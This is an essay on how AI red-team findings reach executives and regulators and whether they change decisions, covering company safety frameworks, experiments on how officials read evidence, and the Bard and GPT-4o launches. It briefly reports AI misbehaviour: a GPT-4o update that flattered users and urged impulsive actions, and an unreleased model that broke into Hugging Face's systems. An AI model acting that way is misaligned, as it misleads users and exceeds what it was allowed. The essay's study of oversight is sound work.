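# How AI red-team findings reach decision makers and whether they change decisions

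## Who decides, what a finding is, and how its influence can be judged

AI red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking or misusing an AI system to find its failures before others do. The people who do this, or the AI systems that do it for them, are called a red team. Red teaming is one kind of evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Other evaluations are more like exams, with fixed tasks and a score. A finding is a result that bears on risk, such as a model giving a beginner useful help with a pathogen or a simple trick getting past a filter. Testers can rarely act on a finding themselves, so they have to get it to a decision maker, who may be a chief executive, a board member, a minister, a regulator or a legislator.

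OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that it gave more than 100 outside red teamers access to successive versions of GPT-4o over several months before launching the model in 2024. The effect of such testing depends on what happens next. In the summer of 2026, test results and expert assessments led OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out "critical cyber capabilities" in an unreleased model, Astra. The company then paused work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had described that level of ability in a written policy the year before and specified a consequence for reaching it. Nobody therefore had to argue for a pause from scratch, as many testers without such a rule would have to do.

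A finding can affect decisions about releases, safeguards or governance. At the big developers, the chief executive or a deputy decides whether a model is released, when and to whom. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, argued that a private company should not be the one to decide whether its potentially dangerous product reaches the public. Safeguards are measures that lower risk, such as filters, access limits, security controls or retraining. Executives approve the major ones, while engineers can fix smaller failures during development without a formal decision. Governance decisions change the rules themselves. A company can amend its own policy, and legislators and regulators can write binding law, sometimes modelled on company policies. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, traces California's SB-53, New York's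 RAISE Act and the EU AI Act partly to such policies.

### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's written policy on which test results require which safeguards, or a halt. It uses capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that the company names in advance. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One shared feature it lists is a commitment to stop development if a dangerous capability appears before the protections against it are in place.

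OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches Critical when it opens an unprecedented route to such harm. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and OpenAI must halt development until it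 has specified which safeguards would suffice.

People still have to judge whether a model has crossed such a threshold. OpenAI sets "indicative" scores for its automated tests and then makes what it calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence. It also treats any single round of testing as a lower bound, since better tools or prompting may later draw more out of the same model. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to meet new laws, OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also found its threshold for automated AI research hard to judge. In February of that year, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

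Companies can also loosen the rule. According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level of capability. Version 3.0, of February 2026, separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow those recommendations if other companies do not. It cites a collective action problem, in which the world may end up less safe if one careful developer stops and the others carry on with weaker protections. That argument is serious, but the effect of a test is much harder to trace without an unconditional promise to pause. Crossing an Anthropic threshold once could have forced a stop, and now calls for analysis, planned protections and a published case. OpenAI has a narrower escape clause, which lets it adjust its safeguards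 if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than the rival.

### The path at OpenAI

OpenAI's testers begin with automated evaluations. To approximate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, they use its highest settings and a version that almost never refuses. They compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert red teaming, laboratory studies or tests by an outside evaluator (an organisation outside the company that tests a model or reviews the company's safety claims). A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out how severe harm could occur, the protection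 against each route to harm, the evidence that the protection works, and the remaining risk. After considering both reports, the group recommends deployment, further testing of the safeguards, or different conditions of release. Under its rules, it tries to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which inclines it to recommend adding a safeguard rather than blocking a launch.

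None of this binds the chief executive, who makes every final decision, personally or through a delegate, including the decision to accept leftover risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without the group. Under the framework, the group has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the chief executive and can demand reports and review decisions, which the board may reverse. In an update for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) described the committee's power as authority "to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved".

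The committee now belongs to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, and the directors of an Irish subsidiary oversee risk for EU purposes. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they obtained a promise that the new corporation's directors would consider only the company's mission in safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that tracks the restructuring terms. So people who report a finding at OpenAI have to persuade the chief executive through a committee that the company's leadership picks, but the board can step in and has legal reasons to listen.

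Parts of this arrangement are changing. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In September, it argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results. If OpenAI adopts this as a rule, findings could influence the decision to continue training, months before any launch meeting.

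### The path at Anthropic

Anthropic used to compile internal Capability Reports, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own pair of reports parallels Anthropic's practice. The central document in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the Risk Report, which covers all of the company's public models and some that it uses only internally. It appears every three to six months rather than with each new model. A system card, by contrast, is the document a company publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. If a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, the company must also produce a separate analysis of that model.

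Internal experts draft the Risk Report, and colleagues look for gaps and weak methods. Trusted outsiders usually comment too. The draft and the criticism then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can appoint directors.

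The board and the Trust therefore learn of an ordinary decision after the two officers have made it. But both must approve the report if the marginal risk argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a danger that other developers' models already create. Requiring approval here is sensible because the argument gets easier to make as competitors get more careless.

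Outside review also tends to come late. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review and must approve the reviewers. Reviewers receive the report, with few or no redactions, within a week of its going to the board, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the executives have decided, so a reviewer's finding is more likely to affect the next decision than the current one. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier. For now, the policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously.

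### Four ways to deliver a finding

Both companies' procedures run on documents. Governments and legislatures often meet findings in other forms, and the form affects what the audience can check.

| Format | What the audience receives | How far it can question the evidence | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written report | Methods, results and caveats in text, from a public system card to a confidential memo | Readers can test the reasoning, but only on the material that the writers included | A dated text that others can quote, if they can get it |
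| Live demonstration | The system's behaviour in person, or a turn at the keyboard | The audience can ask for another attempt on the spot, but cannot easily tell how typical the behaviour is | Often only a press account or the memory of those present |
| Workshop | A part in the work: discussion, hands-on testing, or a tabletop exercise, in which participants play roles and decide as a scenario unfolds | Participants can challenge the organisers at length, within a scenario that the organisers wrote | A summary, if somebody writes one |
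| Dashboard | A few indicators, with regular updates | Readers can follow a trend but seldom reach the individual tests behind it | A series that shows what was visible on a given date |

In practice the formats mix. Anthropic regularly briefs its Trust as well as sending it reports, and a demonstration may end with a paper copy for the minister's staff. It would take experiments to tell whether officials respond differently depending on the format. The last column matters for reconstructing events later, because reports leave a trail and demonstrations mostly do not. A history that relies on documents will therefore tend to make reports look more influential than they were.

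### How to tell whether a finding changed a decision

A finding changed a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe that directly. The best indirect evidence is an earlier plan on record, a finding, a visible departure from the plan, and confirmation from someone who gains nothing by giving it. The fact that a safeguard followed a test is weak evidence, because the company may have planned the safeguard anyway. A company's own statement that a test changed its decision deserves some weight but also some suspicion, since every developer would like its testing to look consequential.

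Findings can also matter without changing any one decision. The sociologist Carol Weiss distinguished seven senses of "use" in *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* (1979). The field has since worked mostly with three broad categories, and *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King) traces their history. Instrumental use changes a specific decision, as when a company moves a launch date after reading a finding. Conceptual use changes how people think. For example, a legislator who has watched a model deceive its tester may ask different questions for years without citing the occasion. Symbolic use means citing evidence for a decision already made, as when a company that has settled on a launch quotes the red team's more favorable sentences.

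Weiss thought officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. Conaway, who has worked on bringing research and policy together, thinks conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. If that holds for AI, a search limited to cancelled launches will miss most of the findings' influence. *Defining evidence use* adds "imposed use", a type Weiss and two colleagues described in 2005, in which a higher authority requires people to use evidence. A capability threshold comes close to this, though the authority is usually the company itself.

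The causes of OpenAI's rewrite of its framework are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments: the test results on Astra, and an incident in which another unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Only the Astra results were a finding in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had also written in the 2025 framework that it expected to update the text before any model reached Critical, so the finding may have affected only the timing of the revision. Purely symbolic use looks unlikely, though, because Constantin reports that OpenAI also introduced new monitoring that adds roughly 20 percent to computing needs, more than companies usually spend on a symbolic gesture. An outsider cannot tell how much of that spending was due to the test results and how much to the break-in.

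*Current Empirical Research on Evaluation Utilization*, a review of studies from 1971 to 1985, sorted the influences on the use of evaluations into features of the evaluation and features of the setting in which people decide. Judging an AI case fairly requires considering both, and six questions cover them.

1. Who found it? Company staff, outside evaluators and government testers differ in access and in what they stand to lose.
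2. In what form did it reach the decision maker?
3. Who decided, and could anybody overrule them?
4. Had anyone set a rule in advance that tied such a result to an action?
5. What changed: a release, a safeguard, a rule, or nothing that outsiders can see?
6. How strong is the evidence that the finding caused the change, against rival explanations such as an incident, a competitor's move, cost or a new law?

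### The cases nobody publishes

Answering any of these questions requires a public record, and companies produce most of that record themselves. OpenAI promises to release its test results for "major deployments", and it publishes a system card when a model launches, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that never launches. If an executive reads a bad result and quietly drops the project, the finding has had the largest effect it can have, but outsiders may never hear of it. Some cancellations become public, as that of GPT-6.1 Astra did in September 2026, but nobody knows what share they make up. Smaller successes also go unseen, because when red teamers work on early versions of a model, engineers can fix a failure before any committee meets, which leaves no decision to study.

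Other omissions make the companies look better. A company has far more reason to describe a test that led to a new filter than a warning that executives read and set aside. Such warnings become public through departing employees, journalists or lawsuits, which are more likely to reveal quarrels than routine neglect. Anthropic's rules reduce this problem somewhat by requiring the company to disclose the existence of each redaction in a public Risk Report and to look back, in the next report, on decisions to use covered models internally. Neither requirement applies to a model that the company abandoned before using it.

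The published cases leave out some findings that stopped a release, which makes testing look less influential than it is, and some that decision makers ignored, which makes it look more influential. Nobody knows how many of either are missing, so the published cases cannot be used to calculate how often findings change decisions. They can show that findings do change decisions, and sometimes by what route.

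## What experiments show about how officials take in evidence

Experiments can show how people respond to a finding once it reaches them. Researchers give similar people different versions of the same evidence and compare what they believe or do afterwards. Most of this research comes from fields other than AI, such as intelligence, climate science, official statistics and economic development. In AI testing, as in these fields, readers misjudge how likely or certain a result is, and organisations often fail to act even on results from their own trials.

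### Words for probability

In March 1951, American intelligence agencies warned policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent put them at about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had in mind. More than a decade later, he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that their answers ranged from 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20.

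Kent and a colleague drew up a scale to prevent this. "Almost certain" meant about 93 percent, give or take 6, and "probable" meant about 75 percent, give or take 12. "Probably not" meant about 30 percent and "almost certainly not" about 7. Kent reserved "possible" for events to which analysts could attach no odds, and he didn't want anyone to modify it with adjectives such as "serious". The scale never became an official glossary. Kent called his opponents the poets, but he accepted one of their arguments, that many readers will miss a precise meaning however carefully the writer chooses the word. A CIA survey, which Wark described in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, partly supported this. Respondents generally agreed on "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed widely about other terms.

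When AI companies say they cannot rule something out, they are using a version of Kent's plain "possible", which gives no odds. OpenAI, for example, concluded that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. Kent would have accepted that wording if the testers really could not estimate the odds. OpenAI's safety framework had already attached an action to that level of capability, but without such a rule, one executive may read the phrase as legal caution and another as a serious warning. Kent also worried that analysts who listed many trivial possibilities would make readers less alert to the important ones. Companies run the same risk if they say at every launch that they cannot rule something out.

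The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, adopted an official scale for converting probability terms into numerical ranges. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether it works. They showed 223 volunteers at an American university 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers used a slider to mark the probability they thought the scientists intended in each one. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's conversion table at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside the term in every sentence.

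| Term | IPCC's meaning | Median reading, no number in the sentence | Median reading, number in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the extreme terms to mean less extreme probabilities than intended. The typical volunteer who saw only words took "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three, the same as "unlikely", and a quarter of the volunteers put "very likely" below 70 percent. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences. The conversion table helped only a little, so defining terms in an appendix will probably not help much either. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more, but 41 percent of best estimates still fell outside the official range, down from 53 percent.

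Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found the same pattern in 24 countries and 17 languages, and including numbers in the text again brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, argued that part of the problem is the IPCC's scale, because its ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are much narrower than in ordinary usage. When he and his colleagues redrew the boundaries to fit how people use the words, the share of interpretations that matched the definitions rose from 26 percent to around 40 percent.

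A company that calls its model "very unlikely" to help a novice make a weapon may mean one chance in a hundred. Many readers will assume a much higher probability, so the model will sound more dangerous than the testers believe it is. If the company writes that a model "very likely" can break into a hardened network, readers will assume a lower probability than the company meant. In both cases their estimates move closer to even odds, which give a decision maker the least reason to act firmly.

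### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Testers may fear that their audience will stop listening if they attach a range to a result. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and another on the BBC News website, reported in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. In the first experiment, some participants read that an estimated 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read instead that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". Other groups read similar texts about tigers in India and global temperatures.

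Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and left trust in its source almost unchanged. The vague sentence lowered trust more, by 0.55 standard deviations for the number and 0.21 for its source. Among 1,531 readers of a real BBC article on unemployment, a range made the figure seem less certain but had no significant effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. Even on immigration, which divides British opinion, people's prior attitudes did not change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

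The same experiments produced two smaller results relevant to writing up AI tests. Words such as "estimated" or "around" did not make a number seem any less certain, so a writer who relies on them has in effect not disclosed any uncertainty. Participants did notice when a number came with a range, but halving or doubling the width of that range did not significantly change how certain they thought the number was.

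In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries at the start of the Covid pandemic. They used the estimate that 17 percent of infected people aged 70 to 80 needed hospital care. Adding the range of 10 to 34 percent slightly lowered trust in the figure and had no significant effect on trust in its source. An unquantified caveat again lowered trust more. A second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, found much the same effects for forecasts of deaths as for current figures. This is reassuring for AI testers, whose findings are often about what people will do with a model after its release.

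The participants in these experiments were members of the public who rated their trust and had no decisions to make. An official who dislikes a finding may use a wide uncertainty range as a reason to wait. The experiments also dealt with uncertainty about the number itself, which Kerr and colleagues call direct uncertainty. Much of the uncertainty in AI testing is indirect and concerns the quality of the evidence behind the number, such as whether the testers found everything the model can do or whether a harmless laboratory task resembles the dangerous one. Such doubts are hard to express as a range, so reports usually list them as caveats. The experiments give some reason to worry about unquantified caveats, but they did not test caveats about the quality of evidence.

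### How officials weigh a study

A careful reader gives more weight to a precise study than to a rough one. Bayes' rule describes the ideal weighting. In its simplest form, the reader's new estimate equals the old estimate plus k times the difference between the study's result and the old estimate. The weight k is V / (V + v), where V is the variance of the reader's earlier belief (how unsure the reader was) and v is the variance of the study's result. A larger study has a smaller v, so k is closer to 1 and the new estimate is closer to the study's result.

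Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, to guess how much an early childhood program would raise test scores in their town. The officials learned the size and location of a real study and could buy its result with some of their lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who received a result shifted their guesses towards it, and shifted them further when the study was larger, although about a quarter of the officials did not change their guesses at all.

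The officials still responded too little to sample size. A study from Colombia had 10.9 times as many participants as one from Jamaica. Under Bayes' rule and some simplifying assumptions, the ratio of the weight officials put on the study to the weight they put on their earlier belief should also have been 10.9 times as high for the Colombian study, but it was only 1.8 times as high. An official who gave the Jamaican study 50 percent of the weight should therefore have given the Colombian one about 92 percent, but the observed 1.8-fold difference implies about 64 percent. Hjort and colleagues could not tell whether the officials trusted the large studies too little or the small ones too much.

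Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness with a different method. Their 400 participants were policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers, met mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. In the main experiment, participants assigned probabilities to the possible effects of an imaginary program to raise school enrolment. They then saw invented results, including one that was two percentage points better or worse than they had expected, with a narrow confidence interval, a wide one or none, and assigned probabilities again.

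Participants paid too little attention to the width of the intervals, a bias that Vivalt and Coville call variance neglect. They also changed their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Together, the two biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10 percent larger than a perfect Bayesian with the same starting belief would. Participants were also overconfident, and the ranges of effects they considered plausible were 31 percent narrower than a Bayesian's. The researchers among them were not significantly less biased than the policymakers, so a scientific adviser may not correct an official's mistake.

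It is less clear whether officials prefer good news. Hjort and colleagues found little sign of this bias among the Brazilian officials, though their estimate for the larger studies was imprecise. The bias would make executives who are about to launch a model slow to accept alarming test results, but the evidence is too divided to count on that. The evidence for variance neglect is stronger, since both teams found something like it.

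The way evidence is presented can reduce these errors. Vivalt and Coville's participants came closer to the Bayesian ideal when they saw sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. Toma and Bell (2022), in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact*, tested two other aids, one that set programs side by side and one that combined several features of a program's impact into a single figure. Their participants were 192 US federal employees from 22 agencies, according to the Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Understanding and improving how policymakers respond to program impact*. Without the aids, the employees' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33 with respect to impact, meaning that they valued a program that did twice as much good as another only about a quarter more. The aids raised the elasticity by 0.20, so the same doubling would increase the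 valuation by about 44 percent. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports that officials with more experience of evaluation were no more sensitive than the rest.

Researchers can also measure which features of a study influence officials' choices. The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026) describes an experiment in which policymakers compared pairs of programs and chose which, if either, to recommend for a pilot or for full use. The researchers varied the sample size, the type of study and the information about cost to separate the effect of each. The same design would suit AI findings. Researchers could vary who ran a test, how many people took part and whether the model's safeguards were switched on, to see which of these influence regulators.

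### From believing to acting

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues tested whether evidence changes officials' decisions as well as their beliefs. From 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a convention, they randomly chose 881 to invite to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade more people to pay their taxes. The mayors who came also received a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their towns sent such reminders. In the control group, 32 percent of towns did, and attending the session raised the probability by 10 percentage points. Only 37.9 percent of the invited mayors attended, so the average gain across everyone invited was nearer 4 points.

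This is unusually good evidence that a briefing can change what governments do, because the invitations were assigned at random. It is weaker evidence that the research itself persuaded anyone. As Hjort and colleagues acknowledge, some mayors may simply have learned at the session that reminder letters exist, or a recommendation without the research might have worked as well. The policy they chose was also cheap, easy and politically harmless, and it brings in money.

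American cities were slower to act on their own results. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to the letters and messages governments send. The researchers went back to 67 city departments and found that the cities had adopted the tested change in 27 percent of cases. The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. Collins (2024), in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, points out that cities adopted 25 percent of the changes whose estimated effect was negative, almost the overall rate.

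The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had altered a message that the city already sent. If it had, staff could keep the new wording the next time the letter went out, but if the trial had created a new message, somebody had to keep sending it. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so the cost of postage and printing is unlikely to explain it. They concluded that the main cause was probably organisational inertia. Experts and practitioners who were asked to predict the results overestimated how closely adoption would follow the evidence. The cities did not assign trials to old or new messages at random, so some other difference between the two kinds of trial may explain part of the gap in adoption.

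The Brazilian and American results are consistent, because in both countries officials acted when doing so meant a small change to something they already did. The American departments had run the trials themselves, so telling them the results again would hardly have helped, but many had no routine into which the change would fit. The Brazilian mayors lacked the information, but their towns already collected taxes, and a third of towns sent reminders without any prompting.

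### One trial, three headlines

Testers often measure danger with an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI help. Suppose a company runs one with 80 people who have no laboratory training, and 14 of the 40 who use the model succeed, compared with 8 of the 40 who work without it. The testing team must summarize this result in one line for the chief executive, who has to decide whether to release the model.

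The team could write that the model produced "75 percent more successes", since 14 is 75 percent more than 8. A chief executive who sees only this figure will be inclined to hold the release. But the figure doesn't show how often people succeed without help. It would be the same if successes rose from 4 in 1,000 to 7 in 1,000, which might call for a different decision.

If a report describes a rise from 20 to 35 percent as "15 percentage points more," the chief executive learns that if 100 such people tried, about 15 more would succeed with the model than without it. The increase sounds moderate and might lead to a release with extra filters. The figure also sounds like one that another trial would reproduce, but that is far from certain with 40 people in each group.

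The team could also report "no significant difference". The 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100, runs from about 4 percentage points fewer successes to 34 more. Because the interval includes zero, the result is by convention not statistically significant. A busy reader could take this to mean "no difference" and approve the launch. This is the most misleading of the headlines because, even if the model truly added 15 points, a trial this small would give a significant result only about one time in three. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, the company would need about 140 people in each group.

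If the company had instead tested 400 people in each group, with 80 successes without the model and 140 with it, the rise would still be 75 percent, or 15 points, but the interval would shrink to between about 9 and 21 points. Under Bayes' rule, an official who expected no uplift, with a standard deviation of 10 points around that guess, should raise the estimate to about 8 points after the small trial and about 14 after the large one. The officials Hjort and Vivalt studied would probably have distinguished less between the two trials.

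An honest report would give the counts first, then the estimate, the range and the limits of the test. It could say:

> Fourteen of 40 people succeeded with the model and 8 of 40 without it. The best estimate is 15 more successes per 100 people, but the data are compatible with anything from 4 fewer to 34 more. For a reader who began with no view either way, there is about a 93 percent chance that the model helps. The trial was too small to tell a slight effect from a large one. It used a harmless stand-in task and did not measure the chance of an attack.

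Even with this, the chief executive still needs to know how to decide when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards for any model that adds at least 25 points. If the company treats the threshold as crossed unless tests rule it out, it must add the safeguards, since the true figure could be as high as 34. If it treats the threshold as crossed only when tests prove it, it can release the model as it is. OpenAI has taken the first, more cautious approach with some of its models. The company should choose an approach before it sees the result, because afterwards everyone involved will know which one permits the launch.

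### Applying this to AI findings

Some of this advice would take almost no effort to follow. A system card should put a numerical range beside each probability word, in the same sentence, and give the number of participants or test runs beside each result. Testers can state a range with little risk to their credibility, but they should avoid saying only that results are uncertain. Toma and Bell's results also support giving comparisons. A new model's uplift figure will probably mean more to a minister if it appears beside the figures for its predecessor and for an ordinary web search.

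If AI companies behave like the American cities, a finding's fit with existing routines will predict its effect better than its strength does. A weak result that calls for adjusting a filter may lead to action within days, while a strong one that calls for a new team, a new law or an unplanned delay gets a respectful hearing but no action. We would then expect many changed safeguards and few cancelled releases, even where the evidence against a release was good. Setting a capability threshold in advance helps by making the response to a finding part of the routine. None of these experiments compared a written report with a live demonstration, a crisis exercise or a running chart, so they cannot show which would best overcome inertia.

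The comparison with AI is weakest for rare catastrophes. School enrolment and tax payments are common events, so a mayor who sends out tax reminders can see whether more people pay. A chief executive who releases a dangerous model and sees no attack in the first year has learned little about the risk. Verbal categories are also too broad to distinguish very low probabilities. The IPCC's lowest category, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything under 1 percent. For an attack that would kill 5,000 people, that includes both a probability of 0.9 percent, which means 45 expected deaths, and one in a million, which means 0.005. Nobody can run a trial of the attack itself, either. An uplift trial covers only one step, and experts have to guess how many people would try and how many of those would obtain the materials.

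Average effects are also a poor guide to how a single person will respond. A session that raises adoption by 10 points among hundreds of mayors is a success, but at an AI company the final decision may rest with one chief executive, who could belong to the quarter of people who do not change their minds at all. The mayors had no reason to resist reminder letters, whereas a delayed launch costs a company money and may lose it customers. The mayors also heard the evidence from their own national association and well-known universities, and Hjort and colleagues do not know how the mayors would have responded to a less trusted source. An advantage of a small audience is that testers can check whether it has understood. Kent learned what his phrase had conveyed because its most important reader asked him about it.

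AI systems also change faster than the programs studied in these experiments. Vivalt and Coville told participants to treat the results they saw as repeated studies of one program, and a reminder letter will work about as well next year as it does today. But a company may replace its AI model before a large uplift trial ends. A chief executive can then learn less about the coming release from a 400-person trial of last year's model than from a 40-person trial of the new one, and the usual advice to trust the larger study would be wrong.

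## How Google Bard and GPT-4o launched despite testers' doubts

Google released its chatbot Bard in March 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Both companies had asked staff to try the product first, and both released it even though some of those staff thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI's testers had little more than a feeling, but Google's reviewers had put their objections in a formal risk evaluation.

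### Bard

ChatGPT's success in late 2022 alarmed Google, which had no comparable product for consumers. Senior leaders declared a "code red" that December, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Insurance Journal republished as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Bloomberg drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. One employee who tried Bard before the launch called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its instructions for landing a plane would often have caused a crash. Nearly 7,000 people viewed a February message that described Bard as "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

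In March, two reviewers in Google's Responsible Innovation group submitted a risk evaluation. Two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that the reviewers had recommended blocking Bard's release, and that Jen Gennai, the group's director, removed the recommendation and played down the risks (reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). Bloomberg's sources said that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Google opened Bard to some users on March 21.

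Gennai told the Times that reviewers were not supposed to weigh in on whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected "inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks. She told Bloomberg that she then sent the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they chose a limited launch with stronger guardrails and disclaimers. That November, Google vice president Elizabeth Reid testified at the company's antitrust trial. She rejected a government lawyer's suggestion that Google had rushed Bard out after Microsoft announced its own chatbot, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Google VP Says Bard Chatbot Wasn’t Rushed Out to Beat Microsoft* (2023).

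Parts of this account are well supported. Bloomberg saw screenshots of the employees' complaints. The Times reviewed a recording in which Gennai recalled Google's top lawyer telling executives that releasing AI was "the company priority". Gennai's own statements confirm that she changed the evaluation and that senior leaders received her version. Only unnamed sources say that the reviewers recommended a block and that she softened the risks. The claim about the recommendation is credible, since Gennai would have had little reason to explain that reviewers had no say on the launch unless they had tried to influence it. Nobody outside Google can judge whether her version was milder without seeing both versions. If it was, the leaders who decided on the launch may never have read what the reviewers actually found.

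Google also told the Times that it had released Bard as a limited experiment because of these internal debates, which would mean the objections had some effect. But Bloomberg's sources said leaders had already decided after the code red to call new AI products "experiments", hoping the public would forgive their faults. If so, the label came before the evaluation and is poor evidence that the evaluation had any influence.

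### How OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o case is better documented because OpenAI described its own mistake in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A sycophantic chatbot flatters users and agrees with them whether or not they are right. OpenAI found that the GPT-4o update also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI trains a model by giving it prompts, rating its responses with several reward signals, and making highly rated responses more likely. For this update, engineers added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

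Some staff had warned that overusing such user signals could make a model unsafe, according to a Wall Street Journal passage that ziyunli quotes in notes on *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Engineers kept relying on the signals because GPT-4o was so popular.

The finished candidate then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update | Role in the decision |
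|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | Counted in favor |
| Expert spot checks, or "vibe checks" | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk to it at length | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off | Advice only |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | High scores, but no test for sycophancy | Could block a launch |
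| Small A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a few users who received the new version | Users liked it | Counted in favor |

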